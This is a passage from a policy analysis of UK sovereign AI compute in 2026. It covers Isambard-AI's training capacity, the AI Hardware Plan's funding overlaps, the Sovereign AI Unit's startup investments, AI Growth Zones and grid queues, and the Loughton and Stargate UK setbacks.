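The Sovereign AI Unit offers a startup up to one million GPU hours (one GPU hour is the use of one AI chip for one hour). Running all of Isambard-AI for three months would provide nearly 12 million. With 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of training data, one million GPU hours would train a model of about 16 billion parameters, and three months of the full machine would train one of about 190 billion. These estimates assume that the chips use 16-bit numbers and achieve 40% of their rated peak, which is typical of a well-run training job, and that training takes about six operations per parameter per token.

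Leading developers no longer publish such figures for their best models, so the comparison depends on outside estimates. The estimates below for GPT-4 and Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, come from the research institute Epoch AI. The last row extends the Grok 4 estimate to the end of 2026, assuming growth of 4.1 times a year, and could easily be several times too high or too low.

| Training effort | Operations | Compared with one grant |
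|---|---|---|
| One million GPU hours | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| All of Isambard-AI for three months | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 12 times |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 15 times |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 350 times |
| A frontier model in late 2026 | 3.7 × 10²⁷ | 2,600 times |

With no other users for three months, Isambard-AI could train a model on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It would need more than 50 years to match the last row of the table.

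Comparing raw computation somewhat exaggerates the gap, because developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less of it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took 2.8 million GPU hours on comparable chips. Isambard-AI could repeat that run four times in three months. DeepSeek's figure leaves out failed experiments and earlier research, which can use more computing time than the final run, but it suggests that Isambard-AI could train a useful British model. Cosine's plan to train Lumen Sovereign there is not absurd, although calling the result a frontier model would be an exaggeration.

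Most users have taken on more modest projects. The University of Bristol lists work on language models for Welsh, Gaelic and Cornish among the machine's applications. UK-LLM, a project led by University College London, built its Welsh model by taking Nemotron, a family of open-weight models from NVIDIA, and training it further on Welsh text. This is a sensible use of a public supercomputer, since American companies have little reason to perfect their models' Welsh. But NVIDIA carried out and paid for the expensive first stage of training in America.

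### The AI Hardware Plan and the repeated £750 million

The UK government published its AI Hardware Plan on 8 June 2026, with a headline figure of £1.1 billion. The government breaks this down into £750 million for a new supercomputer, up to £150 million for a venture fund, £120 million for hardware innovation, £80 million for skills and £18 million for hardware security.

The supercomputer will join the AI Research Resource and combine several types of chip. It is due to start running in 2030, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*. The government will spend £400 million of the £750 million on specialised chips. Of this, £150 million will go through an advance market commitment, a promise to buy chips that meet a specification if a company can make them. This is meant to give young chip design firms an anchor customer, which the Bennett School says British AI companies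 lack. The chips are mainly for inference, which means running finished models, rather than for training new ones.

The £750 million includes the £400 million that Starmer announced on the morning of 8 June, a few hours before the full plan appeared. Reuters' *UK sets out $1.5 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding* (2026) described the plan as building on that commitment, which makes it easy to count the money twice. A separate £750 million is for a national supercomputer at Edinburgh, which will replace the older ARCHER2 and serve scientific simulation as well as AI. DSIT expected it to open in early 2027.

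| Sum | Purpose | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Up to £2 billion (2025) | All public compute to 2030 | Includes the next two rows |
| Up to £750 million (2025) | Edinburgh supercomputer | Separate from the AI Research Resource |
| Over £1 billion (2025) | Twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource | Includes about £750 million for spending from 2027 |
| £750 million (2026) | Mixed-chip supercomputer | May be the £750 million in the row above |
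| £400 million (2026) | Specialised chips | Inside the mixed-chip supercomputer |
| £150 million (2026) | Advance market commitment | Inside the £400 million; £100 million of it announced earlier |
| Up to £150 million (2026) | Venture fund run by Playground Global, an American investor | Separate from the commitment to buy chips |

The fourth row matters most because DSIT had already provisionally set aside about £750 million in 2025 for later expansion of the AI Research Resource. A year later, the government announced a "new" machine for the same resource at the same price. It has not said whether this is the same money, but the matching figures suggest it is. If so, the government had already promised about two-thirds of the £1.1 billion and has only given more detail about how it will be spent.

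The Hardware Plan gives no AI exaFLOPS figure for the new machine. If it cost as much per chip as Isambard-AI and the eightfold improvement arrived in full, £750 million would buy about 560 AI exaFLOPS, enough to pass the target by itself. That calculation may not hold for specialised inference chips, and chips ordered in 2028 would miss some of the improvement. Delay is probably the larger risk, because nearly all the remaining expansion seems to depend on one unusual machine that opens in the target year. A delay of a few months would push it past the deadline.

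The government planned to award the £150 million commitment in summer 2026, but it does not appear to have announced a winner by early December.

### How the Sovereign AI Unit invests

The Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million, plus £60 million added by the October Budget. James Wise, a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton, became its chair in 2025. The unit used to belong to DSIT, but responsibility has probably moved to the Cabinet Office, which published the unit's two investment announcements in November 2026.

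Its first projects, according to the roadmap, included a fellowship to bring AI researchers into British laboratories and £8 million for OpenBind, a consortium building an open dataset on how drug-like molecules attach to proteins. None was an investment in an AI company. The roadmap also lists partnerships with Anthropic and Cohere, a Canadian model developer, as a way to gain a British "stake" in frontier AI. DSIT put the word in quotation marks and explained that it meant keeping those companies invested and present in Britain, whereas an investor's stake would be part-ownership of the companies.

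Since April 2026 the unit has worked mainly as a venture fund. The UK Sovereign AI Fund offers young companies £1 million to £10 million in exchange for shares, on market terms, although its website also lists an upper limit of £20 million. It also offers fast-tracked visas for foreign recruits, access to national datasets, and awards and contracts worth up to £10 million.

The compute grants may be the most distinctive part of the offer. A full grant of one million GPU hours is equivalent to about eight days of Isambard-AI's entire capacity. Spread over a five-year life, the machine's £225 million cost is roughly £1 per GPU hour before electricity and staff, so a full grant is worth about as much as the fund's smallest investment. But capacity is limited. The unit had backed eleven companies by September, according to The Datatech Times' *UK Sovereign AI Unit backs eleven companies with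 £500m mandate* (2026). If all eleven had taken a full grant in the same year, they would have used almost a quarter of Isambard-AI's time.

The unit's first investment was in Callosum, which writes software that lets AI models run across different types of chip, as the planned supercomputer will require. The unit also invested in OLIX, a chip designer that had already raised $220 million, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*. On 11 November it joined the British Business Bank, a state-owned lender and investor, in backing Fractile, which designs inference chips (Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026)). Twelve days later it invested in Agon, which makes autonomous defence systems, alongside the government's National Security Strategic Investment Fund. Wraight's *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF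 make first joint deal* (2026) reported that Agon raised $70 million at a valuation of $450 million and that the state's share was undisclosed.

### A stake in what?

None of these four companies trains frontier models, although recommendation 50 created the unit to maximise Britain's stake in frontier AI. Foundation models are among the fund's five priority areas, but it is looking for new approaches that avoid "hyperscaler budgets", meaning the spending of the largest cloud companies. The fund has £500 million, which is too little to match that spending.

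The argument that the fund is too small rests mostly on how little its investments can buy. Fractile's latest round exceeded £500 million and valued the company above £5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026). At that valuation, the fund's standard maximum of £10 million buys at most 0.2% of the company. A holding that size brings little profit and no say in where Fractile builds its chips or whom it sells them to. The technology executives who wrote to Burnham in September wanted forty times the fund's original budget, though mainly for infrastructure.

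The fund never set out to pay for the whole AI stack. Its website says that Britain "does not need to build every model", and the Hardware Plan is equally selective. A few million pounds can matter a great deal to a company with ten employees, and if one such company succeeded, Britain might gain the leverage that Kendall wanted. This seems the right strategy for £500 million, but it is narrower than the one Clifford proposed, and ministers have never fully admitted the change.

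After selecting layers, the state still has to decide which companies need its money. Clifford argued for intervention because private investors would not fund a new challenger, but they were clearly willing to fund both Fractile and OLIX. Fractile had raised £165 million in May, six months before the state invested, and OLIX was already one of the best-funded young companies in Britain. Callosum looks like a better use of public money because it was at an earlier stage and its software has an obvious public use.

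Small shareholdings also do little to keep a successful company British. Google bought DeepMind and SoftBank bought Arm, and a 0.2% holding would not have stopped either sale. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 already lets ministers block foreign takeovers of AI and chip companies on security grounds, even if the state owns no shares. British ownership would not remove the dependence on foreign factories either, because the most advanced chips are made mainly in a few places overseas.

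The £400 million for chips probably gives the government more influence than the fund does. A chip designer can find other investors, but few buyers will put an unproven processor into a national supercomputer, and a large order could decide whether the company survives. But the government may soon own shares in some of the bidders, which would give it a financial reason to choose their chips over better ones. It therefore needs to publish how it scores the bids before it picks a winner.

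## AI Growth Zones and who controls their data centres

Clifford expected public supercomputers to supply the smallest share of Britain's computing power. His plan calls private data centres in Britain "domestic compute", and AI Growth Zones are the government's main way of getting them built.

### What designation changes

Local authorities and developers proposed sites, and the government chose among them based on their land, power supply and room for large-scale construction, according to Barbour ABI, a construction data company. Computer Weekly reported that the government wanted each zone to reach at least 500 megawatts (MW), about a hundred times what Isambard-AI draws.

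The main benefit of designation is help with the electricity grid, which DSIT's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) called the "single biggest blocker". Designation does not give a developer planning permission or construction funding. The department promised a new mechanism to give zones priority for capacity freed when other projects leave the connection queue, and another to reserve capacity for a zone at a particular point on the network. It was also exploring ways for developers to build their own high-voltage lines and substations. It estimated that the whole package could bring power to a site up to five years sooner.

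Some zones will also get cheaper electricity from April 2027. Scottish wind farms sometimes generate more power than the lines running south can carry, and dealing with the surplus costs money. A data centre near the wind farms can reduce that cost by using some of the surplus, so DSIT plans to pass the savings on as a discount of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. DSIT estimates that a 500 MW data centre could save up to £80 million a year.

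DSIT proposed that national planning policy should give significant weight to the zones. It also set aside £4.5 million for a team of specialists to help local planners, and said ministers could take over stalled applications.

The planning changes apply only in England, which has two of the five zones, and the discount covers only Lanarkshire and the North East. The North East is therefore the only zone that gets both. The two Welsh zones get neither, but they still qualify for help with the grid and up to £5 million each for local AI schemes.

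### Five zones and £28.2 billion

| Zone | Designated | Developer | What was promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culham, Oxfordshire | January 2025, as the pilot | UK Atomic Energy Authority with a private partner | 100 MW, rising to 500 MW |
| North East England | September 2025 | Blackstone, an American investor, at Blyth; Nscale at Cobalt Park | £10 billion from Blackstone; 1.1 gigawatts (GW) across the zone |
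| North Wales | 13 November 2025 | Site on Anglesey | 3,450 jobs |
| South Wales | 20 November 2025 | Vantage Data Centers, an American company, and others | £10 billion |
| Lanarkshire | 29 January 2026 | DataVita, a Scottish company, with CoreWeave, an American one | £8.2 billion; up to 500 MW |

The three sums in the table add up to £28.2 billion, which developers have promised to spend over several years. The government's one-year progress report gives the same total and describes the zones as "generating" that investment and "creating more than 15,000 jobs". In a statement published by UK Parliament, ministers said more cautiously that the zones were "expected to support up to 15,000 jobs".

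The government had said the North East zone could attract up to £20 billion, apparently on top of Blackstone's money, but this even larger figure had weaker support. According to *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026), whose author advised the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, the group asked for the basis of the figure under freedom of information law, and DSIT replied that it was an estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. The article adds that ten large data centres in the region had received planning permission six months before the zone existed, so they cannot be attributed to its designation.

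Much less money has been firmly committed than promised. In August 2026 the government announced £300 million for Lanarkshire (Cabinet Office, *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment*, 2026), less than 4% of the sum promised there. Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* reports that the money will pay for expanding an existing data centre and building a second. It also reports that South Wales had secured its first commercial commitment for capacity and that delivery was uneven across the zones.

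By early December 2026, no new data centre appears to have opened because of a designation. Some older data centres were running inside the zones, including about 35 MW at Cobalt Park, a business park in North Tyneside.

### From application to connection

A large data centre usually needs a new grid connection, which it gets roughly as follows:

1. The developer applies to the local network company. If the project is large enough to affect the national transmission network, the National Energy System Operator (NESO) assesses it too.
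2. Engineers work out whether the existing lines and substations could carry the extra load, allowing for the projects already in the queue.
3. The developer receives an offer. Accepting it secures a place in the queue but creates no obligation to build.
4. If the network lacks room, its owner has to reinforce it, which can take years. Meanwhile the developer looks for planning permission, finance and a customer.
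5. The network company switches on the supply.

Joining the queue has traditionally cost little more than the studies and paperwork. As a result, contracted demand in the queue rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, according to *Curate* (2026), a consultation that the energy regulator Ofgem published on 29 July. About 315 data centre projects account for some 73 GW of that, while peak demand in all of Great Britain was 45 GW. London, the country's main data centre hub, had only about 1 GW in operation in 2025, according to the engineering consultancy Buro Happold (2026).

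Most of these projects will probably never be built. Ofgem estimates that the data centres in the queue would cost £693 billion, around 23% of Britain's annual GDP. That is more than the roughly $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together expected to spend on AI infrastructure worldwide in 2026. The British total would be spread over many years, but it is still implausibly large for a medium-sized country.

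Ofgem's explanation is that a grid connection is valuable even to someone who doesn't intend to run a data centre. Land with power and planning permission sells for far more than land without them, so some firms collect sites hoping to sell one or two to a large technology company. Others apply in several places because they expect some applications to fail. There are many such developers and comparatively few customers for the finished buildings. Owners of at least 9 GW of planned battery projects had also converted their places in the queue to data centres by August 2025.

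Ofgem proposed two remedies, both of which would cover projects already in the queue:

- *A commitment fee.* Developers of data centres above 40 MW would put up security of between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when they accept an offer. They would get it back when the site is connected and lose it if they drop out. For a 90 MW site that comes to between £21 million and £64 million.
- *Milestones.* Developers would have to show at set stages that they had a credible customer, finance, technical ability and orders for electrical equipment that takes a long time to arrive. Those who failed could lose their place.

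Respondents to an earlier consultation mostly supported a fee, but more of them preferred one that rose over time or that Ofgem would return in stages. Ofgem chose the single upfront payment because it would do most to keep weak projects out, but conceded that a developer who has already paid has less reason to withdraw early. Ofgem planned to decide later in 2026, while the government worked separately on moving strategic projects up the queue.

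These reforms seem sensible, but they can free capacity only where a speculative project was holding it. Somebody still has to build new lines and substations where real customers already use all the network's capacity.

### Loughton loses Microsoft

The best-known project affected by grid delays is in Loughton, Essex, where Nscale, a British company that builds and runs AI data centres, planned to turn an old scaffolding warehouse into what it called Britain's biggest AI supercomputer. Nscale and Microsoft announced the project in September 2025, during Donald Trump's state visit. Nscale pledged £2 billion, and Microsoft agreed to be the main customer. *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026) describes a 50 MW facility that could grow to 90 MW, with 23,040 NVIDIA chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI has. Running continuously at 90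 MW, it would use as much electricity as about 315,000 homes, according to Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026).

The data centre's opening had already slipped from 2026 to the first half of 2027, partly because Nscale wanted newer chips, according to Eastern Eye's *Microsoft backed AI data centre faces opposition over power demands*. Nscale still expected electricity by the end of 2026, but grid officials then told the company they did not expect to supply the site until the 2030s. Microsoft confirmed on 19 October that it had pulled out, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026).

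Nscale said it remained committed to Loughton and was looking for other sources of power. According to Sifted, it was in talks with the American company Bloom Energy about using fuel cells to generate electricity on site. Nscale blamed a "London-wide grid issue", and Microsoft said its decision concerned a single site. Their business elsewhere supports both statements. They still work together in Norway, Portugal and the United States, and Nscale's share prospectus lists agreements with Microsoft worth $44 billion, according to *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026). Britain lost the project mainly because other countries could supply electricity sooner.

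Loughton is not in an AI Growth Zone, so its failure doesn't show that the zones are failing. If anything, it supports the government's argument for steering data centres away from London. But it also shows that announcements of data centres, inside the zones or outside them, are unreliable until the grid connection is certain.

### The pause at Stargate UK

Stargate UK was supposed to be inside an AI Growth Zone. OpenAI, NVIDIA and Nscale announced it in the same week as the Loughton project and named one site, Cobalt Park. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) said only that the company would "explore" taking up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, with the potential to reach 31,000 later.

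On 9 April 2026 OpenAI paused the Stargate UK project. It said it would go ahead when "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that OpenAI was cutting its spending plans before a stock market listing.

OpenAI's complaint about energy costs is credible, because British industrial electricity was already the most expensive in Europe, according to National Technology News' *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation*. The Growth Zone discount was evidently not enough to change OpenAI's mind. Its complaint about copyright rules is weaker, because Britain's dispute is over whether developers may train models on copyrighted work, and OpenAI had presented Stargate UK as a place to run finished models. Computer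 Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* quotes Bill McCluggage, a former government technology official, who thought OpenAI was reducing its risks before the listing and perhaps pressing ministers for more support.

There may also have been little to pause, since Computer Weekly found no construction and no planning applications for new data centres at Cobalt Park. In July the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited the site before the announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026). People familiar with the preparations told the Guardian that the government had rushed Nscale and OpenAI into an agreement because it wanted something to announce during Trump's visit, according to a summary by the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026). Nscale said its chief commercial officer had been to North Tyneside. OpenAI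 repeated its April statement when asked about visiting the site, and it appears not to have restarted the project by early December.

### Does British soil mean British control?

OpenAI described Stargate UK as "sovereign capacity" because its models would run on computers in Britain. That description conflates several kinds of control, which are easier to distinguish when Stargate UK is compared with a publicly owned computer.

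| | Stargate UK, as planned | Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Location | North Tyneside and other British sites | Bristol |
| Ownership | Nscale, a British company backed by NVIDIA | Publicly funded; the University of Bristol runs it |
| Law that binds the operator | British law for Nscale; American law as well for OpenAI | British law |
| Chip supply | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Control of the models | OpenAI | Approved users, who can install open-weight models |

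Location gives Britain some power over a data centre. British courts and regulators can enforce their rules on the site, and sensitive data can stay in the country. In an emergency, ministers might take over the building, but they would probably get the processors without a working copy of OpenAI's model or the staff to run it.

British ownership of a data centre gives the UK less control than it seems to, because the customer usually decides what runs there. Nscale is British, but two American companies, Microsoft and Anthropic, account for about 85% of the value of its contracts, according to Patrizio. Blackstone, which owns the site in Blyth, is also American.

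The law that binds the operator matters more than where the servers are. Servers in Britain would not have kept Fable 5 available in June 2026, because the American order covered foreigners wherever they were. OpenAI would be just as exposed to a similar order at Cobalt Park. American courts can also require American companies to hand over data they control abroad, under the 2018 CLOUD Act.

Isambard-AI avoids most of this, although it still depends on the US for chips. If the US government blocked replacements or upgrades, the chips already in Bristol would keep running and the machine would age over several years, so the effect would be slower than that of a ban on a model.

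The government could get some of the same protection in a private data centre by reserving part of it under contract and running open-weight models there. It planned something similar at Culham, where it wanted a private partner to provide "secure, dedicated public sector computing capacity", according to Computer Weekly. That capacity would count as sovereign compute under Clifford's definition, because the state would decide who used it. None of the promises for the other four zones depends on reserving capacity for the public sector, so for now those zones mainly give Britain more data centres.

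### Jobs, bills and water

The government's case for the zones rests on jobs, investment and security of supply. Its figure of 15,000 jobs looks high. Nscale expected its £2 billion site at Loughton to create 250 permanent jobs, or one for every £8 million. At that rate, the £28.2 billion promised to the zones would create about 3,500 permanent jobs, so the official figure probably includes construction work and jobs at other businesses. Many of those jobs will end when construction finishes.

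English councils will keep all the growth in business rates, the tax on commercial property, in their AI Growth Zones for 25 years. DSIT expects this to be worth £5 million to £10 million a year for each completed site. Donald Campbell of the campaign group Foxglove warned that national services could bear the cost, according to EconoTimes' *UK AI Taskforce Seeks Business-Rate Incentives for Data Center Hosts* (2026). Ministers can reply that there would be no revenue to share if the data centre were never built, which is a good answer for projects that the zones attract but a weak one for projects that already had planning permission.

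DSIT argued that data centres in Britain protect sensitive data and make the country more resilient to global shocks. Critics reply that foreign companies will control many of these data centres. DSIT called its approach "pragmatic not isolationist" and accepted that some work would run abroad. This approach is reasonable for most commercial uses, but it would not protect a hospital from losing its AI model if the American supplier had to switch it off.

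Power is the most serious local objection. Loughton Town Council asked Nscale for evidence that its site would not strain the local grid or raise bills. DSIT promises that the Growth Zone discount will cost other customers nothing, because savings on surplus wind power will fund it. But data centres run day and night, and on a still day one in Lanarkshire adds to demand like any other large user. Whether DSIT can keep this promise therefore depends on how carefully officials calculate the savings.

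DSIT's paper on the zones does not mention water. Culham is in the Thames Water region, which the Environment Agency classes as seriously water-stressed. Data centres that cool their chips by evaporation can use a lot of water. Developers can install closed systems that reuse the same water, but these usually need more electricity. The government could make such systems a condition of zone status in dry areas.

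Residents have also had little say in the policy. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* (2026) criticises the government for pressing ahead without a national public consultation, while businesses made up 79% of the organisations at ministerial meetings on data centres between July 2024 and June 2026. Residents can still object to individual planning applications, but ministers have given themselves more ways to intervene in them.

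Collins (2026), in *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities*, reported that in October the government was considering a "covenant" that would make data centre companies invest in nearby communities. The building programme has not slowed. Chen (2026), in *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*, reported that in November the growth minister said data centres would continue as "essential infrastructure" projects.
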